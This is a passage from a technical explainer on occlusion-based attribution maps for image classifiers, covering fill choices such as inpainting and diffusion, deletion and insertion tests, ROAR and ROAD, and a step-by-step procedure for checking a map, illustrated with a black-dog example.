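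Generating the fills also takes time. The inpainter needs about 0.2 seconds for an image of 512 by 512 pixels on a graphics processor, so filling the 4,356 patch positions one at a time would take about 15 minutes, not counting the classifier's runs. The network also returns only one completion for each hole, and Yi and colleagues point out that a single completion can't replace an average over everything that might have been there. In the meadow example, an inpainter that always painted the most probable content would fill the hole with grass every time, and the drop would be exactly zero.

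### Diffusion models and fills with a purpose

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To fill a hole, the software restores the visible pixels at each step so that the new content develops to match them. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, use such a model on microscope images of lymph nodes from the CAMELYON16 collection. They trained it only on normal tissue, so it fills a region that contains a tumour with healthy-looking tissue.

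One paper uses generated tissue as a fill to test existing heatmaps, not to build an occlusion map. The researchers made heatmaps for 100 tumour images with seven methods, replaced the highlighted regions with generated tissue and measured the drop in tumour probability. They ranked the methods by this drop, then by how well their heatmaps matched tumour outlines drawn by experts. Five of the seven methods held the same place in both rankings with generated tissue, compared with three for the best simple fill (reported in the paper as 71% and 42%).

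This is weaker support than the percentages suggest. In the expert-based ranking, five of the seven methods score between 0.644 and 0.648 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their order could easily change with another hundred images.

Afshar and colleagues also measured how different the filled images looked from the originals, using LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them and gives identical images a score of 0. When the most important regions were filled, the diffusion model scored 0.038, blur 0.070 and black 0.111. Afshar and colleagues take the low score as a sign of realistic fills. Agarwal and Nguyen use the same measure on their bird images but count a high score as good, because an image should look different once the bird is gone. Both readings have some merit, but the measure can't distinguish a realistic fill from one that failed to remove anything,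 since a fill that left every pixel unchanged would also score 0.

The model of Afshar and colleagues is trained only on normal tissue, so it always fills the patch with normal tissue. Conditional sampling instead fills the patch with what might plausibly be there, which near a tumour would often be more tumour. Filling with normal tissue tests whether the score depends on the region being abnormal, which suits a map for the class "tumour". The map reveals little about the role of normal tissue, because replacing normal tissue with more normal tissue should change the score only slightly, even where the classifier uses that tissue as evidence.

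Text-guided diffusion models allow an even more specific change. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the patches that a map ranks highest, steering the image towards the classifier's second-ranked class. Like *IBO*, it tests finished maps. It uses only some classes, because Stable Diffusion fails to paint others, especially finely distinguished ImageNet classes. It also repaints no more than half of the image, because beyond that the model often just adds another object. Because the repainted region contains new evidence for a rival class, a change in the score reflects more than the loss of the original content.

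Classifiers can also come to rely on generated content. In *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026), one version of a classifier sees fragments of wall paintings with surroundings filled in by a generator. The area around the fragment accounted for 28% of that version's positive attribution, compared with about 10% for two versions without generated surroundings. This is a reason to check what a generator has filled in before interpreting a drop in the classifier's score, although the result does not come from an occlusion experiment.

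### When the surroundings predict the evidence

Realistic fills reduce the effect of an unnatural-looking image on the classifier, but they can also restore the evidence the patch was supposed to remove. Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of a freight car in a photograph with grey, and the probability of "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.391. When an inpainter filled the same area, it completed the car, and the probability fell less. The grey square itself may have caused some of the larger drop. But the smaller drop doesn't show that the covered part was unimportant, because the inpainter had replaced it.

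With inpainting, small patches are likely to produce faint maps, particularly for objects with repeated or symmetrical parts, because the inpainter can restore the covered part from what is still visible. A larger patch helps if it covers the whole object, since the inpainter then has only the background to continue. Inpainting may also hide a classifier's dependence on the background, one of the faults an occlusion map should reveal. For example, if dogs in the training photographs usually stand on grass, an inpainter trained on the same photographs will tend to paint grass around a dog, so the map may not show that the classifier depends on grass.

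Sturmfels and colleagues mention a debate over whether attribution should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". Two small classifiers show what is at stake. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the brightness of two regions that always match in real images, as the two halves of a symmetrical object might. Each pair is either black (0) or white (1), equally often. The classifiers are

$$f(x) = x_A \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 2x_A - x_B$$

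They return the same score for every real image, although $f$ uses only A and $g$ uses both regions. For an image in which both regions are white, the expected drops are:

| Sampling | Drops of $f$ for A and B | Drops of $g$ for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½ and 0 | 1 and −½ |
| Conditional | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Conditional sampling always restores the covered region from the other one, so both maps are blank. The blank maps correctly show that neither region adds information to the other, but they do not show that $f$ uses only A. Marginal sampling reveals the difference between the classifiers by creating images in which A and B are inconsistent.

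Those images never occur in reality. If the classifier will only receive ordinary photographs, its behaviour on impossible ones may not matter, and a real network's response to them can be arbitrary. But that behaviour matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what happens when dirt covers one half of the lens, because the two classifiers will then behave differently.

With a single patch, conditional sampling never gives importance to a region that the classifier ignores, since no fill there changes the score. The Shapley value with conditional fills can give importance to such a region. For the classifier $f$, it assigns ¼ each to A and B, even though $f$ ignores B, because seeing B reveals the value of A. The attribution to B correctly reflects how A and B are related in the data, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which pixels $f$ uses.

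A generative fill also adds a second network whose errors the reader has to consider. Yi and colleagues answer that anyone can look at the fills and judge them, which is a good argument for saving the filled images alongside the map. If a grey patch causes a large drop in the class score and an inpainted patch causes none, the filled image helps explain why. The region may still contain important evidence if the inpainter has redrawn the dog's ear. If it has painted plain wall over plain wall, the classifier was more likely reacting to the grey square, although it could still depend on the wall.

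The choice of fill therefore depends on the question the map is used to answer. The table gives the number of classifier runs each fill needs per patch position.

| Fill | Question it answers | What it removes | Blind spot | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local mean | Does the score depend on how the region differs from its surroundings? | Detail and distinctive colour | Uniform regions of any colour | 1 run |
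| Blur | Does it depend on fine detail? | Texture and sharp edges | Smooth regions and broad shapes | 1 run |
| Random noise | Does it survive when noise replaces the region? | All original content | Noise-like textures, and mid-grey if only average brightness matters | 1 run per fill |
| Farthest colour | Does it survive a large change in every pixel? | Original colours | Shapes recognisable in reversed colours | 1 run |
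| Histogram | Does it depend on how the colours are arranged? | Arrangement of the pixels | The image's most common colours | 1 run per fill |
| Patches from other images | What does the region add to what images usually show there? | All original content | Content most images share at that place | 1 run per fill, often 10 |
| Gaussian given the ring | What does it add to what nearby pixels predict? | Detail the ring can't predict | Predictable regions | 10 runs |
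| PatchSampler | The same, with more realistic fills | Detail the wider surroundings can't predict | Predictable regions | 8 runs, plus sampling |
| Inpainter | What does it add to one plausible completion? | Objects that fit under the patch | Anything the network redraws | 1 run, plus about 0.2 seconds |
| Diffusion model of normal tissue | Does the score depend on the region being abnormal? | Abnormal tissue | Evidence in normal tissue | 1 run, plus many denoising steps |

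## How to test a map and compare fills

A map can look sensible and still describe the classifier badly, so researchers check whether its ranking of pixels predicts how the class score changes. The most common check, the deletion test, covers the pixels from the highest ranked to the lowest and records the class score after each step. If the ranking is right, the score falls quickly, so the area under its curve is small.

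The insertion test works in reverse, starting from an image made entirely of fill and restoring the original pixels in the same order. A good map makes the score rise quickly, so a larger area under the score curve is better.

Suppose an image has five equal regions. The class score is 0.10 plus a contribution from each visible region: 0.40, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. A good map ranks the regions in that order, while a poor map puts the last two regions first. The area under the curve is the curve's average height, with the first and last points counted at half weight.

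| Regions covered or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, good map | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, poor map | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Insertion, good map | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, poor map | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

A random ranking has an average area of 0.50 in both tests, so the poor map does worse than chance. An area of 0.57 is hard to interpret without that baseline.

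The two areas for each map add up to 1 here because the score is a sum of separate contributions, so the same map must do better on both tests. With real classifiers, the map that does better on one test can do worse on the other. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, tried their own attribution method with grids of different sizes. As the maps became sharper, the deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. They explain that maps that pick out important places sharply score better on deletion, while spread-out maps score better on insertion because they restore more of the supporting evidence. Large patches produce spread-out occlusion maps, so large patches may score better on insertion for this reason alone.

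Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so doubling every value in a map does not change the result. Gevaert and colleagues describe another test, Sensitivity-n, that uses the values themselves. It covers random sets of pixels and measures how well the drop in score correlates with the sum of the map's values for those pixels. This is a demanding test for an occlusion map, because the drops for separate patches need not sum to the drop from covering those patches together, even when each separate drop is correct.

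Covering most of the image also makes it unlike any image the classifier was trained on. Gevaert and colleagues therefore stop deleting after 15% of the pixels, as Samek and colleagues did when they introduced the test in 2015.

### Why a test can favour its own fill

Deletion needs a fill, just as the map did. If both use the same one, the test can repeat the map's mistake. The earlier two-region example shows how. Its score is $3 - 4x_1 + 2x_2$, with region 1 black and region 2 white. A map made with black fill ranks region 2 first, and a map made with white fill ranks region 1 first. Their deletion areas are:

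| Fill used for the map | Deletion with black fill | Deletion with white fill |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| White | 4.5 | 2.0 |

In each deletion test, the map made with the same fill gets the lowest score, which is the best. The black map gives region 1 no importance, and the black test doesn't reveal this error because covering region 1 with black leaves the classifier's score at 5. A map can therefore score well with its own fill and still wrongly give a region zero importance.

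Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much a matching fill helps on a real network. They calculated Shapley values for ResNet-50 with four fills, then tested the resulting maps with each fill. One fill came from a simple inpainting algorithm that continues the surrounding colours into the hole. When they tested with this fill, on a scale where a random ranking would score 0, maps made with the same fill scored 0.47 and maps made with the dataset's average colour scored 0.40.

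Blücher and colleagues conclude that matching fills work best. Their results mostly support this, though in two of eight comparisons a fill taken from training images beat the matching fill by 0.0015 or less.

The advantage of a matching fill was also smaller than some differences between methods. Shapley values with the worst-matched fill still beat layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network. LRP scored 0.35, and plain occlusion scored 0.33 even with a matching fill. These tests divided each image into only 25 regions, so they don't show how a small sliding patch would compare.

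### Rankings that change with the fill

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) made maps for over 2,000 ImageNet images with more than 15 attribution methods, using the same ResNet-50 throughout, and ran the deletion test with 11 fills. Some fills were noise or single colours. Others shuffled the image's own pixels or scrambled its spatial frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make up an image.

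The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill, so someone could promote a method by choosing a fill that made it look good. The rankings were just as unreliable for a vision transformer, which Picard and colleagues tested with nine fills and 6,000 maps.

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020) introduced a method called ABELE and compared it with others by recolouring the pixels that each map ranks as less relevant and counting how often the classifier's answer stays the same. When the pixels were recoloured white or grey, ABELE was among the best methods on most of the datasets. With black, it was no better than its competitors on pictures of clothing and did poorly on MNIST, where the background is already black.

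Picard and colleagues found that insertion gave steadier rankings than deletion for ResNet-50, but they don't recommend it. At each step, they measured the distance between the network's internal features for the altered image and those for the nearest training image. By this measure, about 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the area under the deletion curve came from in-distribution ones. They argue that the method that brings the image back into distribution fastest scores best on insertion, and that this makes the rankings look stable.

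This is a good reason to distrust insertion, but the comparison makes deletion look better than it is. Most of the area under a falling curve comes from the early steps, when the image is nearly intact, so some of deletion's advantage is due to the curve's shape. The ranking also depends on the gaps between curves. In the five-region example, the good and poor deletion curves differ most when two regions, or 40% of the image, are covered.

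### The linear case

Picard and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the best method depends on the fill, even for a linear score, $f(x) = a + \sum_i w_i x_i$. It helps to start with a test that uses any fixed fill $c$. Covering a set $S$ of pixels gives

$$f(x) - \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,(x_i - c_i)$$

Covering the pixels with the largest $w_i(x_i - c_i)$ first gives the lowest score at every step. With a fill of zero, this quantity is $w_i x_i$, which is exactly the value produced by occluding one pixel at a time with zero fill. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline, RISE, and the gradient multiplied by the input all rank the pixels in the same order, so all four methods are optimal, as Picard and colleagues state.

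The general formula also shows that the result isn't specific to a zero fill. Occlusion with any fixed fill $b$ gives $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, so it is optimal for a deletion test with that same fill. Picard's result for occlusion is therefore a pure case of the circularity in the previous example.

The proof uses the raw score, but the same ranking is also best for the probability if a single linear log-odds value determines it, because the lowest log-odds at each step gives the lowest probability. The proof's assumption that pixels are covered one at a time matters more. If a sliding patch produces the map, an unimportant pixel beside an important one can get a high value because the same patches covered both, and the ranking may no longer be optimal.

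For their second case, Picard and colleagues add random noise between 0 and 1 to each selected pixel. They conclude that plain gradients, whose values are the weights $w_i$, are now the best maps. The weights matter here because the noise shifts every pixel by ½ on average, whatever its original brightness. The effect on the score therefore depends on $w_i$ alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

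But the proof seems to overlook that the sign is positive. For example, if two pixels have weights 3 and 1, noise raises the expected score by 1.5 at the first and 0.5 at the second. Lower scores are better in the deletion test, so the pixel with weight 1 should be replaced first, but the gradient ranks the pixel with weight 3 higher. Ranking by the gradient is therefore the worst choice under the stated assumptions. It would be the best choice if the noise lowered the pixel values on average, and all rankings would tie if the noise averaged zero.

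The proof also describes a different fill from the one in the experiments, which replace the pixels with uniform noise. With that fill, the best ranking is $w_i(x_i - ½)$, the same as for occlusion with mid-grey. Given these corrections, Picard's specific claim that added noise favours plain gradients is not supported, but the broader conclusion still holds because the optimal ranking does depend on the fill.

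### Removing information and keeping the image familiar

Picard and colleagues want a fill that removes information without making the image unlike those the network was trained on. They measure the first by how far the logits fall as the fill replaces more of the image, and the second by the filled image's distance to the nearest training image. No existing fill did well on both. The fills that removed the most information also produced the images least like the training images.

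However, the two measurements overlap, because logits can fall either when the fill removes evidence or when the strange image disrupts the network. A fill that leaves a dog visible but confuses the classifier would therefore score well for removal. The existing fills do involve a trade-off, but its exact form depends on these measures.

Picard and colleagues also gave a ResNet-50 images that contained nothing but fill. An empty image should provide no reason to prefer any class, so its logits should be nearly equal. But for most of the fills they tried, the network confidently predicted a class. This matters for insertion, which starts from such an image, and for deletion, which ends with one. It matters less directly for a small patch, because a square of fill may not lead the network to the same class as a whole image of it.

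Inpainting produces more natural images but can restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues show an example in which a diffusion model filled in two very different selections of pixels, one of them random, and produced almost the same picture each time. The two selections would get similar deletion scores, so the test could not distinguish a careful map from a random one.

Picard and colleagues make a separate fill for each network. They start with an image whose spatial frequencies have the average strengths found in the dataset. An optimiser then shifts the positions of those frequencies until the features entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that only that layer's constant terms contribute to the logits. They made such images for nine networks, and the images looked very different from one another, which supports their view that no single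 image is empty for every network.

This fill had a better trade-off than the others, partly because of its design: the optimiser pushes the features towards zero, and the test then measures familiarity with the network's features. The optimiser may also miss the best solution, and the method needs access to the network's internals. In an occlusion map, a 32-pixel square cut from a neutral image may not be neutral when placed on a dog.

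### Two orders of deletion in one score

Blücher and colleagues try to make the test depend less on the fill. They run deletion twice, once with the most important regions first and once with the least important first. In the second run, a good map keeps the score high for as long as possible. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) subtracts the first area from the second:

$$\text{SRG} = A_{\text{least first}} - A_{\text{most first}}$$

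In the five-region example, the good map scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and the poor one scores 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14. The first number in each subtraction is the insertion area, because covering the least important regions first produces the insertion images in reverse order.

Combining the runs helps because the fill limits how far a map can beat random order in each one. Suppose covering regions in random order gives an average probability of 0.2. A perfect map can then improve on random order by at most 0.2 in the first run and 0.8 in the second. With a gentler fill that raises the random average to 0.7, these limits become 0.7 and 0.3. They add up to 1 in both cases.

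Blücher and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet images with 40 set-ups, which combined five fills, four region counts and two differently trained versions of ResNet-50. Covering the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and covering the least important first produced 23. SRG produced only 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's result across the set-ups also fell, from more than 0.01 with either order to 0.0005 with SRG.

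They also use the random average to measure the fill, and call a high value a sign of reliability. By this measure, the fill mattered more than the number of regions, the network or the regions' shape. The typical spread was 0.188 between fills and no more than 0.074 for any other choice. A diffusion model scored highest, and its results resembled those of deleting tokens in a vision transformer, which is some evidence in its favour. But a fill that changed no pixels would score higher still, so a high random average can't show that the fill removed anything.

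With fills that had a low random average, a random ranking did better than established attribution methods in either order of deletion. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the falling score in such tests to both lost information and isolated pixels that make the image unfamiliar. A random ranking scatters the covered pixels, so it can lower the score quickly without finding anything important.

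Picard and colleagues reply that SRG isn't stable either. They applied it to 12 attribution methods and 10 fills, and the rankings still changed. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues missed this because none of their five fills removed information strongly. That explanation is doubtful, because one of those fills replaced regions with content from other photographs. This removed all the original pixels in those regions and made the network's confidence fall steeply.

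The number of methods may be a simpler explanation. Twelve methods can change order in far more ways than the smaller group that Blücher and colleagues ranked, and a swap between two methods with nearly equal scores may not matter much. Picard and colleagues show that the ranks change but don't count how many of the swaps are large. SRG is a sensible improvement on a single deletion curve, but its result still needs checking with several fills.

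### Retraining the classifier

Another approach is to train a new classifier that has seen the fill. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image, usually with the dataset's average colour.
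3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Hooker and colleagues repeat the training five times for each attribution method and each share of pixels removed. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels contained information that the new network couldn't find elsewhere.

ROAR trains a new network on the altered pictures, so it doesn't directly test what the original classifier used. If a classifier recognises dogs only by the lawn, an accurate map will mark the lawn. After ROAR removes the lawn from every picture, the new network can learn to recognise the dogs themselves. Its accuracy then stays high, and ROAR scores the accurate map poorly. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison of methods for this reason. Hooker and colleagues also note that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall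 until all of them are removed.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by training a network on only the outlines of the removed areas. For one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. With a plain fill, a retrained network can therefore do well by using the shape of the removed area, and a map that follows the object closely may score worse as a result.

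### A fill that hides the hole

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses a fill that is harder to recognise. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours ⅙ each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If some neighbours are also missing, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't easily recognise the smooth pattern.

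On CIFAR-10, this made the results for eight attribution methods much more consistent. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same two orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
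| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer necessary. The last two rows support this for ranking attribution methods on their data. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. Without retraining, the test is also once again about what the original classifier uses.

A consistent result can still be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD tend to favour blurry maps. Averaging overlapping patches blurs an occlusion map, so the map may score well because of the blur.

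Like the local mean, ROAD's fill barely changes uniform regions, so inside a black dog's coat, a map made with it would miss the same evidence as a map made with a black patch.

### A procedure for checking a map

None of these tests can prove that an occlusion map is correct, and most of them compare methods over many images. Someone with a single map needs to know where its fill could have misled them. The following procedure is based on the evidence about fills and tests, but it is a suggestion, not an established protocol.

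1. **State the fill in raw and normalised units.** With the preprocessing used earlier, for example, black is 0 raw and −2.05 normalised.
2. **Map the distance between each patch and the fill.** Draw the average difference $c(P)$ beside the occlusion map, on the same grid.
3. **Repeat the map with a contrasting fill.** Choose a colour far from the region in question, and don't average the two maps.
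4. **Classify the fill alone.** Give the classifier a full image of the fill and record its top class and the probability of the mapped class. For a random fill, do this several times.
5. **Cover regions known to be irrelevant.** The drops there show how strongly the classifier reacts to the patch itself. Use several regions, including some with the same colour as the region in question.
6. **Use images with planted evidence.** Make images in which one known feature determines the label, train a classifier on them, and confirm that it uses the feature. Then check whether the same patch and fill reveal it.

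The checks that need the least computation come first. The second check needs only arithmetic and identifies every exact false zero. The third takes as many runs as the original map, and the sixth requires training another classifier.

Each check has limits. A classifier may respond neutrally to an image made entirely of the fill but not to a patch of it, since a black square on a wall may resemble a television. The fifth check depends on knowing that a region is irrelevant, and a classifier may use a background that a person would ignore. Small drops at many background positions are reasonable evidence that the patch causes little disturbance, but a few large drops could mean either that the classifier is reacting to the patch or that it relies on the background.

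Planted evidence avoids that uncertainty because the researcher decides what matters. Gevaert and colleagues describe one such dataset, which Yang and Kim made by pasting objects into pictures of scenes. Researchers can train a classifier to name either the object or the scene, so they know which part should count. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) made synthetic birds with removable parts. Removing a beak produces a proper image of a bird without a beak, and the change in the classifier's score can serve as a reference for an occlusion map.

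If an occlusion map finds a feature that was planted to determine the label, that supports the choice of patch and fill. It can't prove that a map of the original classifier is right, since the test uses a different classifier and simpler images. A failed test is more informative, because a fill that misses a feature known to determine the label may also miss similar features elsewhere.

### A black dog under a black patch

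Suppose a classifier correctly identifies a black dog, and an occlusion map made with a black patch shows almost nothing on its coat. The photograph also contains a dark doorway and a pale wall, neither of which should affect the breed. The coat has a brightness of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the same preprocessing as before, the checks might give these invented results:

| Fill | Raw value | Normalised value | Distance from coat | Drop on coat | Drop on doorway | Drop on wall |
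|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −2.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Grey | 0.45 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| White | 1 | 2.50 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The black patch barely changed the coat (a distance of 0.03), so the score drop of 0.00 is not evidence that the classifier ignores the coat. The white patch changed the coat a great deal, and the score fell by 0.34.

Some of that fall may be a reaction to a white square on a dark surface. The doorway is the better control because it is as dark as the coat, so the white patch stands out equally on both. The drop there is 0.06, which leaves about 0.28 for the coat. This estimate is rough, since the classifier may react more strongly to a white square on a dog than on a doorway. A grey patch gives a smaller drop but supports the same conclusion.

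The wall has the opposite problem. Black fill causes a drop of 0.05 there, the largest of the three places in the table, so the original map ranks the wall above the coat. With grey or white fill, the drop is 0.02 or less. The classifier was probably responding to a black square on a pale background.

Classifying an image made only of the fill could reveal another problem. If the classifier gives an all-black image a fairly high probability for this breed, black patches may add evidence for the dog wherever they are placed, and some drops in probability elsewhere will be too small.

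One could plant the evidence by training a small classifier on photographs that each contain a 32-pixel square, labeled by whether the square is black or white. The square's darkness is then the only evidence for the first label. Placing a black 32-pixel patch exactly over a black square leaves the image unchanged, while a white patch should reverse the classifier's answer. This result would confirm what the proof of the false zero predicts.

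If the white patch had also produced a drop close to zero, the coat could still matter, because the uncovered part may be enough for the classifier. The next step would be to try a larger white patch or several patches at once. A deletion test with black fill would not help, because it would miss the coat just as the map did.

### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies, meant for researchers and reviewers. It has no official status. It covers attribution methods in general, so some items need more detail for an occlusion map.

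| Checklist topic | What to state for an occlusion map |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The classifier and its training, the class, and whether the score is a logit, a probability or log-odds |
| Features and display | Patch size and shape, stride, treatment of borders, averaging, enlargement, and whether high or low values mark important regions |
| Reference | The fill in raw and normalised units |
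| Meaning of absence | Whether the fill is fixed, random, taken from other images or generated from the surroundings |
| Approximation and randomness | The number of fills per position, the random seeds and the variation between repeats |
| Sanity check | How the map changes when random values replace the network's weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one test of each, with the fill used in the test |
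| Known failures | Regions close to the fill's colour, repeated evidence and signs of missingness bias |

The sanity check with random weights is less useful for testing a fill than for testing some other attribution methods. An occlusion map is computed from the classifier's own scores, so changing the weights should usually change the map. A false zero is an exception because it appears with any network. If a region stays at exactly zero with several sets of random weights, the patch is probably not changing the image there.

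Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state which baseline they used, or if they present the result as the single correct one. This is a reasonable rule for comparing methods, since different fills measure the effects of different changes to the image. But disclosure doesn't help a reader who can't tell which parts of a photograph match the fill. Even with an accurate caption like "black patch", the reader may take a blank area over a black coat as evidence that the classifier ignores the coat. The distance map shows which parts of the photograph are close to the fill.

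They also say that a baseline of zero is almost always wrong for images and that a blurred or average image is more appropriate. This is too general for occlusion, since zero suited the neutrino images, and average colours and blur have blind spots too.

A sufficient description can be short. For the black dog example, it could read: "Drop in the breed's log-odds for ResNet-50; image 224 by 224 pixels; square patch of 32 pixels, stride 16; each pixel shows the average of the patches that covered it, and high values mark important regions; fills black and white, raw values 0 and 1, normalised −2.05 and 2.50; both maps shown separately, each with its distance map." A second sentence can give the test results, including the drops on the doorway and wall.
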